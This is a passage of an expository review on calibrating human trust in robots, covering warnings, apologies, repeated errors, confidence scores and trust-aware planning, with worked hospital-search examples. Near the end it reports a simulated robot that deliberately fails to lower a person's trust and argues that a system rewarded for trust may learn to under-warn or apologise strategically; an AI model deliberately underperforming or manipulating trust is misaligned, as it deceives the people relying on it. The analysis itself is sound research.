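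Yadollahi and colleagues suggest that Pepper's failures were too disruptive for words to help, since Pepper dropped an object while Furhat only had trouble communicating. Some of the explanations may also have irritated people. Both robots excused an interruption by telling the visitor that "your voice is too low", which blames the visitor for the interruption.

The museum study and the house search don't contradict each other, because they lowered expectations in different ways and measured different outcomes. In the museum study, low expectations alone didn't seem to protect either robot, but the study measured how well people thought the robot could perceive its surroundings and express itself, not how much they trusted it after the failures. Its low-expectation video was a record of incompetence. In the house search, the drone itself gave percentages for its uncertainty about particular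 floors, and this protected trust in it even without an apology.

### When a robot's manner raises expectations

A robot can raise expectations without making any claim about its ability. Topoglu, Krueger, de Visser and colleagues (2026) studied this with a Pepper robot in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the fullest account of the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The others met one that used the same script but stayed motionless and gave none of these signals.

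Each man chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for an item he hadn't chosen, and the researchers recorded whether he changed his mind. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

Once Pepper started making errors, its influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. Accounts differ on whether the expressive version lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive Pepper fell faster and further. According to Drexel University, trust dropped sharply for both versions, but the loss affected what people did only with the expressive one. The researchers' own summary, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust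 faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than its title. It reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

It seems that both versions lost a lot of trust and that people took the expressive robot's errors more personally. When that robot made errors, activity rose in brain areas people use to work out what others are thinking, which didn't happen with the motionless robot. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone researchers usually associate with bonding, also rose, and the men with the most oxytocin trusted the expressive robot least. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the hormone as a sign of vigilance. In the main experiment the errors always came last, so some of the change could reflect the time people had spent with the robot. Further analyses that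 varied the order gave only weak support for the pattern.

Drexel University quotes De Visser's explanation that expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear". If so, an expressive manner has the opposite effect to a warning. Someone who nods and says "uh-huh" at the right moments seems to be following the conversation, so an illogical reply is more surprising from them than from someone who sits still and stares. In the Bayesian example, this corresponds to a lower chance that a reliable robot would fail, so each failure is stronger evidence that the robot is unreliable.

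Pepper neither warned people about its errors nor apologised for them. Ayaz and colleagues want to test repair next, and to include women and other robots. A warning from an expressive robot would also be worth testing, because the robot's words would lower expectations while its manner raised them. If people pay more attention to the manner, a warning such as "I may miss something in this smoke" could do less to soften the loss of trust in an expressive robot than in a plain one.

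## Does dampening keep a team's trust stable when errors repeat?

In most experiments on warnings, the robot failed only once. A robot that works with Ruth for months will fail many times and give many warnings that turn out to be needless. Warnings that protect trust after the first error may stop protecting it as errors repeat.

Trust stability is how consistent a person's trust in the robot is from one interaction to the next. It is a poor goal on its own, because someone who ignores everything the robot does has perfectly stable trust.

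### When should trust change?

Suppose the robot reports 80 storerooms clear, in four groups of 20. Its reports are right 95% of the time in the first and third groups, where the air is clean, and 65% of the time in the second and fourth, which are full of smoke. As before, a check takes 3 minutes and a missed dummy adds 12, so Ruth checks a storeroom whenever she thinks the report is less than 75% likely to be right. The table compares three ways she might estimate this. The second method starts from 80%, the robot's average accuracy across the four groups.

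| Ruth's method | Clean | Smoky | Clean | Smoky | Average error | Expected time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the overall average | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15 points | 192 min |
| Assume each group will go like the last | 80% | 95% | 65% | 95% | 26 points | 240 min |
| Adjust for smoke | 95% | 65% | 95% | 65% | 0 points | 144 min |

When Ruth adjusts her estimate for smoke, it changes by 30 points at a time, but she loses 48 fewer minutes than when she keeps it fixed. When she bases it on the last group, it changes by almost as much, but always in the wrong direction.

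Dampening would therefore stabilise trust usefully if single errors changed Ruth's overall opinion of the robot less, while she still based her decisions about particular rooms on its actual performance. If the robot's camera broke, she should think less of the robot and rely on it less, and a warning that prevented this would be harmful.

Even accurate warnings shouldn't hold trust constant through any number of failures. Maya, the new partner, was 80% sure that the robot was a reliable model. With the same invented numbers as before, this is how sure she should be after several failures in a row:

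| | Start | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warnings | 80% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| A smoke warning before each failure | 80% | 71% | 59% | 46% |

Her odds start at 4 to 1. Each failure without a warning divides them by 8, and each failure after a warning multiplies them by 0.6. A success in an ordinary room multiplies them by about 1.6, so she needs five successes to make up for a failure without a warning but only two for a failure after one. Good warnings should make her trust swing less and recover sooner, but if the robot keeps failing, she should still end up doubting it.

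### Relationship equity as a running balance

De Visser and colleagues use relationship equity to explain how trust develops over many interactions. They treat it like a bank account, where each positive act adds to the balance and each negative act reduces it. They want the robot to track this balance, and they suggest measuring it as the area under a graph of the running total.

The area depends on the order of events. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −3 (these weights are invented), and two robots each attempt ten tasks, succeeding at eight and failing at two. The area is the sum of the running totals after each task.

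| Order | Final total | Area under the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight successes, then two failures | 2 | 43 |
| Two failures, then eight successes | 2 | −21 |

The first task counts towards all ten running totals and the last towards only one, so early failures weigh more. De Visser and colleagues also expect the balance to affect how people interpret new events. A large positive balance may help a relationship withstand a violation, but even a small violation may damage a relationship whose balance is negative.

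Warnings could raise or lower the balance. The theory predicts that calibrated trust increases relationship equity and miscalibrated trust reduces it. An honest warning that brings Ruth's estimate down from 99 to 85 should therefore add goodwill in the long run, even though it lowers her trust today. Needless warnings should reduce goodwill. This gives a robot a reason to be candid early on, when people often expect too much of it.

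The idea is hard to turn into firm predictions. De Visser and colleagues say their model isn't ready for computational implementation. They deliberately don't specify how to measure trust, and they don't say how many successes make up for a failure. The research behind the running total looked at emotional expressions, such as anger or embarrassment, in couples and human teams. A robot may not earn much goodwill by correctly reporting that a storeroom is clear.

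Relationship equity also seems to conflict with expectancy violation theory. A long run of successes should make people more forgiving of a robot's error, but it should also make the error more surprising. In the safari experiment, average trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4 out of 10 when the robot failed after three good weeks of cat feeding, which looks more like surprise than forgiveness. However, everyone had the same three good weeks, so trust might have fallen even further after a shorter run.

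### What repeated errors do to repair

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) studied how well trust repair works when a robot keeps making mistakes. Each of the 240 participants worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after the third mistake. In the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), Robert warns that people who lose trust may start to work around the robot. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust.

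Full restoration is a strange target, though, because a robot that has failed three times at the same job has usually given people good reason to trust it less. The result suggests that a robot can't regain its original level of trust through words while it keeps failing. It doesn't establish that three mistakes are a natural limit, since three was the number used in the experiment. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* lists a related open question, which is whether each method's effect on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity grows or shrinks as violations accumulate.

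In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online experiment by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), trust was significantly lower when a robot made a promise after its first failure and then broke it than when it gave a general apology. The robot's words did not match its non-verbal signals, as when someone says "left" while pointing right. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing that a broken promise damaged trust more than no response. They also report that trust fell most after the first failure.

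A follow-up, *Broken Trust* (2024), replaced the robot with a human actor. Trust fell when the actor first gave mismatched signals but did not fall significantly further when the actor repeated them, whichever repair followed. The choice of repair made a significant difference when the robot repeated its failure but not when the actor did. People may therefore pay more attention to what a robot says about a repeated error than to what a person says, although this compares participants from two separate studies.

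Measuring trust after both successes and failures shows more clearly how it rises and falls. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, with 30 students and a four-legged robot that helped them build a foam-brick wall. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in the store in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed once, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100.

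| | Before the first task | After success | After failure | After the apology | After a pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching bricks | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | – | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Trust fell by 19.5 points after one failure and by 20.1 after the other, so it was no steadier the second time. It regained 44% of the loss after the first apology and 38% after the second. An apology followed every failure, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned without one. The counting failure also may not have come second for everyone. Naderi and colleagues write that they randomised the task order, but they present the results as a single sequence starting with fetching.

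The students' willingness to rely on the robot changed much more than their trust ratings. After one failure, 90% would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63% would. Average trust at the end of each task differed by 4 points. A researcher who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that trust was stable, even though more than a third of the students no longer wanted to use the robot.

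Those students may have been right. The robot had succeeded in only two of its four attempts, and some of the students said two errors in such simple tasks suggested it wasn't reliable enough for construction work. Others thought its apology and admission of the mistake justified one more try. Which group judged better depends on the consequences of a failure. A robot that brings the wrong brick can go back for another, but a wrong count may go unnoticed until somebody needs the missing bricks.

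The apologies restored ratings of the robot's manner more fully than ratings of its competence. After the first apology, ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. Naderi and colleagues also compared the five students who had the best prior opinion of robots with the five who had the worst. Among the sceptics, trust fell further after the first apology, and some of them said they would prefer immediate action on a noisy, hurried building site. That preference is sensible, but five people are too few to establish a pattern.

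Naderi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that after two failures in a row a robot should start showing evidence for its results or ask a person to confirm them. This would be dampening based on the robot's recent record, and it would help most in tasks like counting, where a photo or confidence score lets people check the answer.

### Is the same error easier to accept than a new one?

If expectations matter, a familiar failure should do less damage to trust than an unfamiliar one. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this in their tangram experiment, where the robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth of six puzzles. Of the 54 participants, 18 saw the same failure three times. The other 36 saw three different failures in varying order: the robot froze, misplaced a piece and failed to grip one.

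The robot also reacted to its failures in three ways, and each participant saw each reaction once. It carried on as if nothing had happened, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me" and asked the person to fix any problem, or it named its mistake, apologised and fixed any problem itself. The researchers measured how much participants trusted the robot and how intelligent it seemed to them.

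| What varied | Effect on trust | Effect on perceived intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same failure or different ones | Not significant | Lower with different failures, but only after the second failure |
| Second or third failure | Not significant | Not significant |
| Severity of the current failure | Lower after a severe one | Lower after a severe one |
| Severity of the previous failure | Significant | Not significant |
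| Reaction to the current failure | Higher if the robot acknowledged a bad grip or misplaced piece | Generally higher if it acknowledged one of these |
| Reaction to the previous failure | Significant | Significant |

People who saw the same failure each time reported slightly more trust than the others, but a difference this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the type of sequence had no effect. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it claims that repeating one failure does less damage to trust. The evidence is stronger for perceived intelligence, though that difference had disappeared by the third failure.

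The researchers' explanation is still plausible. People can blame the gripper if the robot fails to grip a piece three times, but if it fails in three different ways, they may conclude that the whole robot is unreliable. A familiar fault is also easier to work around. If the hospital robot always misses dummies behind beds, Ruth can look there herself, but she doesn't know where to look if it misses them for a new reason each time.

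The effect of severity is harder to interpret. The researchers classed freezing as mild and the other two failures as severe, based on how participants ranked them. They write that trust fell more when a failure followed a mild one, especially if the second failure was severe, because people had come to expect only small problems. But they found no significant interaction between the severity of the two failures, so there is little evidence that a severe failure after a mild one is especially harmful. Trust may have fallen more after a mild failure because it was still fairly high. Freezing was also the only failure after which the robot still completed its move, so the effect may have more to do with finishing the job than with severity.

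Trust after a failure also depended on how the robot had handled the previous one. People evidently remembered more than the number of errors, which fits the idea of trust as a running balance.

The experiment doesn't test dampening, because the robot never warned anyone before a particular puzzle, so any expectations about particular failures came from earlier failures. It also doesn't measure how much trust rose and fell, because the researchers collected ratings after the first puzzle and after each failure, but not after the error-free puzzles in between, when trust may have recovered.

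Trust did not fall significantly further between the second and third failures. It seems to drop after the first error and then level off, even without warnings. A researcher studying dampening who warned every participant might therefore credit the warnings for a leveling off that would have happened anyway.

Over longer periods, trust can rise while errors continue. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. They also describe professional dancers who learned to anticipate a robot that at first seemed unpredictable, and logistics workers who learned to make small corrections to an imperfect AI planning system. These people learned the pattern of errors from experience. A good warning could give newcomers some of that knowledge on the first day,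 but it should help less once they can predict the errors themselves.

### Do warnings still work when there are many of them?

Some evidence suggests that warnings can steady trust when a robot's performance varies. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) cites earlier research in which a robot's warnings that its performance might drop prevented declines in trust. But if the robot did get worse, trust in its work under those conditions should have fallen, so preventing a decline isn't enough.

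Nesset and colleagues came closer to testing whether dampening keeps trust stable when errors repeat, since some of their robot's apologies included a warning and the robot then failed again. They mainly emphasise the damage from a broken promise. Because the warnings came with an admission of failure, the study does not cleanly test what happens when a robot warns people before any error.

The driving experiments provide only limited evidence about repeated warnings. Lees and Lee's drivers kept trusting a system whose needless alarms had visible causes. However, after a second request to take over, drivers in the first experiment by Kraus and colleagues had not regained their trust by the last rating.

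Maya's case suggests that the effect of false alarms depends heavily on how often they occur. As before, we assume she thinks reliable robots warn people before 10% of their tasks and unreliable ones before 40%. If the robot gives a smoke warning before each of three consecutive tasks but succeeds at all of them, her belief that it is reliable should fall from 80% to 58%, then 33%, then 15%. But each success without a warning multiplies her odds that it is reliable by about 2.4, so two of them more than make up for one false alarm. Occasional false alarms would therefore hardly matter to her, but several in a row could damage her trust more than a failure would.

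A better experiment would have people work with a robot over four sessions on different days. In each session, the robot would search 25 rooms and get 5 wrong. Only the warnings would differ between groups.

| Group | Errors with a warning | Errors without one | Needless warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warnings | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| General caution at the start of each session | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Specific warnings, few false alarms | 4 | 1 | 2 |
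| Specific warnings, many false alarms | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Half of each group would also hear an apology after every error, to show whether warnings and repair work better together. After each report, participants would estimate how likely it was to be right and then decide whether to spend time checking it. They would find out afterwards whether they had missed a dummy. Otherwise, those who rarely checked would learn little about the robot's errors, and their trust might look stable only because they hadn't noticed the errors.

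The robot's ability should also change partway through. For example, the researchers could fit a better camera before the third session, without telling participants, so that smoke causes far fewer errors and the number of errors falls equally in all groups. If warnings have made trust both stable and accurate, people should still react less to single errors but gradually check fewer smoky rooms. If people have stopped listening to the robot, their trust will look just as steady, but they will check rooms with and without a warning about equally often.

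To test relationship equity, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the same total number of errors but put most of them in either the first session or the last. If the running balance matters, people who saw most of the errors early should react more strongly to one final, identical error. If surprise matters more, people whose robot had been nearly perfect until then should react more strongly.

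### Teams of several people or robots

A warning to one person can affect the rest of the team. De Visser and colleagues use the term "ripple effect" for one member copying another's behaviour, and they cite an experiment in which a robot that expressed vulnerability led people in its group to do the same. A robot that admits it may have missed a corner could make Omar more willing to admit that he skipped a storeroom. This is an extrapolation from that experiment, and people may copy a personal admission more readily than a technical warning.

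Negative behaviour can spread too. In a spiral, one hostile act provokes another, and trust falls as the exchange escalates. De Visser and colleagues also describe teammates who stop coordinating well. Suppose Ruth begins to recheck the robot's rooms without telling it. The robot detects only that she is slow and sends her more rooms. This annoys her, and she trusts it even less. If the robot had told her which rooms it had low confidence in, she could have rechecked only those. The theory predicts that ripples and spirals tend to be positive when relationship equity is high and negative when it is low, but the paper doesn't test this.

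Members of a newly formed team have not yet built up relationship equity, so any trust between them has to be provisional. De Visser and colleagues predict that teams with little relationship equity will rely more on formal work agreements, which state who must do what, for whom, and under what condition. For example, an agreement might require the robot to ask Ruth for a hand check whenever smoke hides more than a quarter of a ward. She would then have less reason to take each such warning as an admission of incompetence, because the team agreed on it before the search began.

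When one robot fails, people also have to decide whether to trust the others less. Suppose the hospital has two robots of the same model. If Maya's doubts are about the model, one failure without a warning should lower her confidence in both robots from 80% to 33%. If her doubts are about the individual machine, her confidence in the other robot should stay at 80%. A worn gripper is a reason to distrust only the robot that has it, but a software fault could affect every robot with the same software. A general warning such as "I may make mistakes" doesn't help her tell these cases apart. If the first robot explains that smoke blocks its camera, she knows to be careful with the second one's reports from smoky rooms as well.

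People also form opinions of robots from what their teammates tell them. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* describes TIP (Trust Inference and Propagation), a mathematical model that combines direct and indirect experience in teams with several people and several robots. The paper's own contribution is a computer simulation of teams of 2 to 10 people and robots. In the simulation, trust was highest (73.2) in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team completed only 33.4% of its tasks. Productivity was highest in the scenario with the lowest trust (38.2). These results illustrate that higher trust can accompany worse performance, but they aren't evidence about how real teams behave, because simulated people follow the rules that the researcher gives them. The simulation also matched published results for only four of the eight influences on trust that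 the researcher tried to reproduce.

In a larger team, the person who hears a warning may not be the one who needs it. Suppose the robot tells Ruth that Ward 7 is "clear, with 65% certainty", and she radios Omar that Ward 7 is clear. Omar usually trusts the robot too little, but he trusts Ruth and doesn't know that the robot was uncertain. The robot could prevent this by marking its uncertainty on a map that everyone uses, so that anyone who sees the report also sees the warning.

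Sending every warning to everybody can also lead to duplicate checks. One check of a ward is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%. If Ruth, Omar and Maya all hear the warning and check the ward separately, they spend 9 minutes instead of 3, and the checks are worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 15%. The whole team may need to know that Ward 7 is doubtful, but the robot should ask only one of them to check it.

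## Can a robot foresee its errors and choose the right response?

In the training exercise, the robot's error rates are given as 5% without smoke and 35% with it. Before each task, a real robot has to estimate its chance of failing. To choose between raising and lowering trust, it also has to estimate how much its partner trusts it at that moment.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) call such a robot calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. The simplest confidence score is the average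 probability of the chosen options. Zollo and Zemel mainly use the score from before the first movement, when a person can still reword the instruction or take over.

This score measures how sure the model is of its next movement, which may have little to do with whether the task will succeed. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested a similar score on 100 simulated attempts at ten tasks. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the score identified the failure only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Godwin then trained the model to be less confident in attempts that end in failure, which raised the figure to 73%. However, the robot's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55%. A small separate detector that did not change the robot's behaviour reached 64%, and the difference between it and the retrained model could be due to chance.

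A calibrated confidence score doesn't always show which answers to check. If the hospital robot is right about 85% of rooms and says "85% certain" about every one, its score is calibrated on average, but Ruth can't tell which rooms to check. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant score like this with its own method, which lowers the robot's confidence when its situation looks unlike successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task.

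| Source of the confidence score | Average gap between confidence and success rate | How often it ranked a failure as riskier than a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the average success rate | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Simple statistical model | 5.6 points | 73% |
| VLAConf | 6.2 points | 88% |

These figures come from simulation. Huang and colleagues also tried VLAConf on a real robot arm and measured its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). A lower score is better. The last column gives the score for always predicting the task's actual success rate.

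| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on a real robot, but the constant did better on all three tasks. The comparison slightly favors the constant over VLAConf, because the constant uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows in advance. Even so, these results give Ruth little reason to rely on the robot's confidence in a particular attempt over its record on that kind of task.

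A warning also has to come in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake. They measured the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%.

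| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation (the new tasks need an unfamiliar skill) | 68% | 39% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% |

On a new task in the real world, the detector was therefore only slightly better than chance.

Podolinsky and colleagues' method can also set the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. In simulation, both limits held on familiar tasks whenever the method could certify a threshold. In 4 to 7 of the 14 test runs it could not, which at least shows a designer that the detector isn't good enough. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of the certified runs, depending on the target.

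The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, which could make a warning more specific. Sometimes the robot may not need to warn anyone. In one demonstration, the detector paused a robot arm that was about to miss a mushroom, and a nudge towards the mushroom let the arm pick it up.

### Estimating the partner's trust

The robot could ask Ruth how much she trusts it, but Webb and Hunt reject pop-up surveys during high-risk missions. Her behaviour is easier to record, but it has causes other than trust. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, point out that an angry or distracted person may look distrustful. They think a robot should not try to correct the person's trust in such cases.

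The robot can also predict a person's trust from its own record. Perkins and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Yang that adds up the robot's successes and failures, with separate weights for each person. Suppose Maya starts with 8 points for the robot and 2 against, and each success adds 1 point for it while each failure adds 4 against. Her predicted trust is the share of points in the robot's favour, which is 80% at the start and 13/19, or 68%, after five successes and one failure. On data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, the model's typical error was about 7 on a 100-point scale.

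Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, report a much smaller error, just under 2 points. They trained a neural network to predict people's trust in an image classifier from the classifier's accuracy, its stated confidence and whether people followed its requests for help. But people saw their previous rating each time they gave a new one, which probably made their ratings steadier and easier to predict. The network also received the correct answer for every image, information the hospital robot doesn't have about rooms that nobody has checked.

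The same experiment shows how useful self-assessment can be. Sixteen engineers and scientists each labelled 50 images with each of two classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One had a second network that had learned to recognise its likely errors, and the other relied on its ordinary probabilities. Each classifier asked for help when it seemed likely to be wrong. These are the averages for the first eight people:

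| | Learned self-assessment | Ordinary probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier errors that people let through | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Times people took over needlessly | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Team accuracy | 95% | 90% |

Trust was also about 34% higher with the better self-assessment. The extra trust was reasonable, because a classifier that asks for help at the right moments is a better teammate even if it makes as many errors. But the experiment doesn't show that predicting trust helped. The classifiers didn't use predicted trust in this first round, and when both used it in a second round with eight other people, better self-assessment had similar benefits.

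Sensors could detect changes in trust without interrupting anyone. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser and colleagues describe brain signals that differed between people watching a reliable algorithm and people watching an unreliable one. Webb and Hunt report an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two mobile robots, and changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Neither result shows how accurately a robot could measure one person's trust during a mission.

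### Detecting overtrust from a person's choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid measuring trust directly. In their online experiment, a simulated drone flew along a road, and at each checkpoint people chose whether it should look for potholes automatically or they should inspect the picture themselves. The method uses three probabilities:

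- P_auto is the chance that the drone's inspection is right.
- P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the chance that the person's own inspection is right.

People also have their own estimate of P_man, which is their self-confidence. Okamura and Yamada define overtrust as thinking that the drone is better at the task when the person is actually better. Undertrust is the reverse. The detection works as follows:

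1. The person chooses automatic inspection, which implies that their P_trust is higher than their self-confidence.
2. The system checks whether P_man is in fact higher than P_auto. If it is, the system flags the choice.
3. If it has also flagged at least one of the previous two choices, it shows the person a cue.

The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. Four groups also received a cue when the system detected overtrust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue.

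| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue mostly kept relying on the drone, even though they could hear the storm and see the reliability indicator drop. A robot that constantly displays its confidence may therefore still need to interrupt people when that figure should affect a decision. The written message worked best, perhaps because it was the only cue that told people to reconsider their choice.

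The written message significantly improved how well people told roads with potholes from roads without them, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many results they got right. The 12-point gain in correct results is still probably real, because the observed figures are very close to those expected from how often people inspected by hand. People's own inspections were right about 86% of the time in bad weather, so doing 22% of inspections by hand should give about 58% correct results, and doing 63% by hand should give about 73%. But only 116 of the 194 participants got far enough to be counted, mostly because the others flew the drone off course, so the results may not hold for less capable operators.

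The experiment tested only overtrust, and the researchers set the drone's accuracy themselves. A real system would have to estimate P_auto, and would face the same difficulties that robot arms have in estimating their chances of success.

The definition also leaves out the drawbacks of doing a task by hand. Ruth's checks never miss a dummy, so P_man is 100%, and the system would flag her for accepting any report. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a factor below 1 when people have a reason to avoid the manual task. In the training exercise, skipping a check makes sense if a storeroom report is at least 75% likely to be right, or a ward report at least 95%, so the factors should be 0.75 and 0.95. The system would then flag Ruth for accepting a report that is 85% likely to be right in a ward, but not in a storeroom.

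### Planning around hidden trust

Okamura and Yamada's system reacts to choices that people have already made. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that plans several steps ahead and accounts for how each action will change its partner's trust. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the partner's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

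The robot clears three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in. The team earns these points:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using data from 222 people, the researchers fitted one model of how trust changes after each outcome and another of how trust affects the decision to step in. If *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, the expected points from letting it continue are

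v = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure),

and the chance that the person lets it continue is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For the glass, raising *b* from 0.7 to 0.9 raises this chance from 35% to 86%. For a bottle, it rises only from 67% to 71%. The robot never observes *b*. It keeps a probability for each level of trust, updates these from what the person does, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of points over the whole task.

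The robot therefore moved the bottles first, to build trust, and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored changes in trust and started with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot planned around trust. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team also earned significantly more points in both experiments.

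In these experiments the robot never failed, so stepping in was always a mistake and more trust was always better. The researchers also studied, only in simulation, a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time and can choose to fail on purpose. This robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust and make them more likely to take the glass themselves.

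Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, while a plan that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The difference supports trust dampening in principle. But no real person watched the robot fail on purpose, and someone who found out that the failure was deliberate might well stop trusting the robot altogether. Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that can could say "I usually drop glasses" and still move the bottles.

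### Trust that is good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt propose that a team should keep trust "good enough" for the task. During a mission, the robot would keep estimating its partner's trust and comparing it with the level the task requires. If the two don't match, the team can raise trust, dampen it, or reduce the trust required by giving a person more control.

The training exercise gives an example of each response. The fourth column shows how likely it must be that a report is right before skipping a check makes sense.

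| Situation | Actual accuracy | Partner's estimate | Accuracy required | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omar, storeroom without smoke | 95% | 60% | 75% | Raise trust |
| Ruth, smoky ward | 65% | 99% | 95% | Dampen trust |
| Omar, smoky ward | 65% | 60% | 95% | Give Omar more control |
| Ruth, storeroom without smoke | 95% | 99% | 75% | None |

Omar is right not to rely on the robot in the smoky ward, so raising his trust would do harm. He could steer the robot's camera himself instead of trusting its judgement about where to look. Ruth's estimate for the storeroom is slightly too high, but correcting it wouldn't change what she does.

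The table also shows why "good enough" can't refer to the partner's trust alone. Ruth trusts the robot enough to skip the smoky ward, so a system that compared only her trust with the requirement would detect no problem. Webb and Hunt address this by recommending trust dampening when a robot's abilities poorly suit the task.

They have not tested the whole proposal, and the continuous loop of estimating trust, comparing it with the task and choosing a response remains a design. The study of matching movements supports one possible way to measure trust, and the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues supports using explanations to restore it.

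### Errors that the robot doesn't foresee

All of these methods can fail when a robot is confident and wrong. Huang and colleagues found that when the lighting or the meaning of the instruction changed, a robot could still have a high success rate but make a few very confident failures. A partner who has learned that the robot's warnings are usually reliable may be least prepared for these errors. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations.

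People therefore still need to check some of the robot's high-confidence reports. If 5% of these are wrong and Ruth checks 60 at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The checks would take her three hours, so they fit better into training than into a rescue.

### What should the robot try to maximise?

A robot trained to keep its partner's trust as high as possible may learn to warn too little. In an invented example, a warning lowers Ruth's trust by 3 points. If she then discovers an error, her trust falls by another 10 points, compared with 20 points if the robot had not warned her. When she discovers every error, a warning protects trust on average only if the chance of an error is above 30%. When she discovers only one error in five, a warning always leaves her trust lower on average than no warning would, even if the robot is certain to fail. Yet she should check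 a ward whenever the chance of an error is above 5%.

Messages can also move trust in the wrong direction. In a small online search game by Perkins and colleagues, people decided each round whether to use a robot's results before seeing them. One robot performed well but warned people that it couldn't identify targets accurately in the next round. The number who used its results fell from 23 to 13. Another performed badly, then apologised and promised to do better, and the number who used its results rose from 10 to 18. People began to ignore the messages after two rounds, but a system rewarded for trust would still have been rewarded for the apology.

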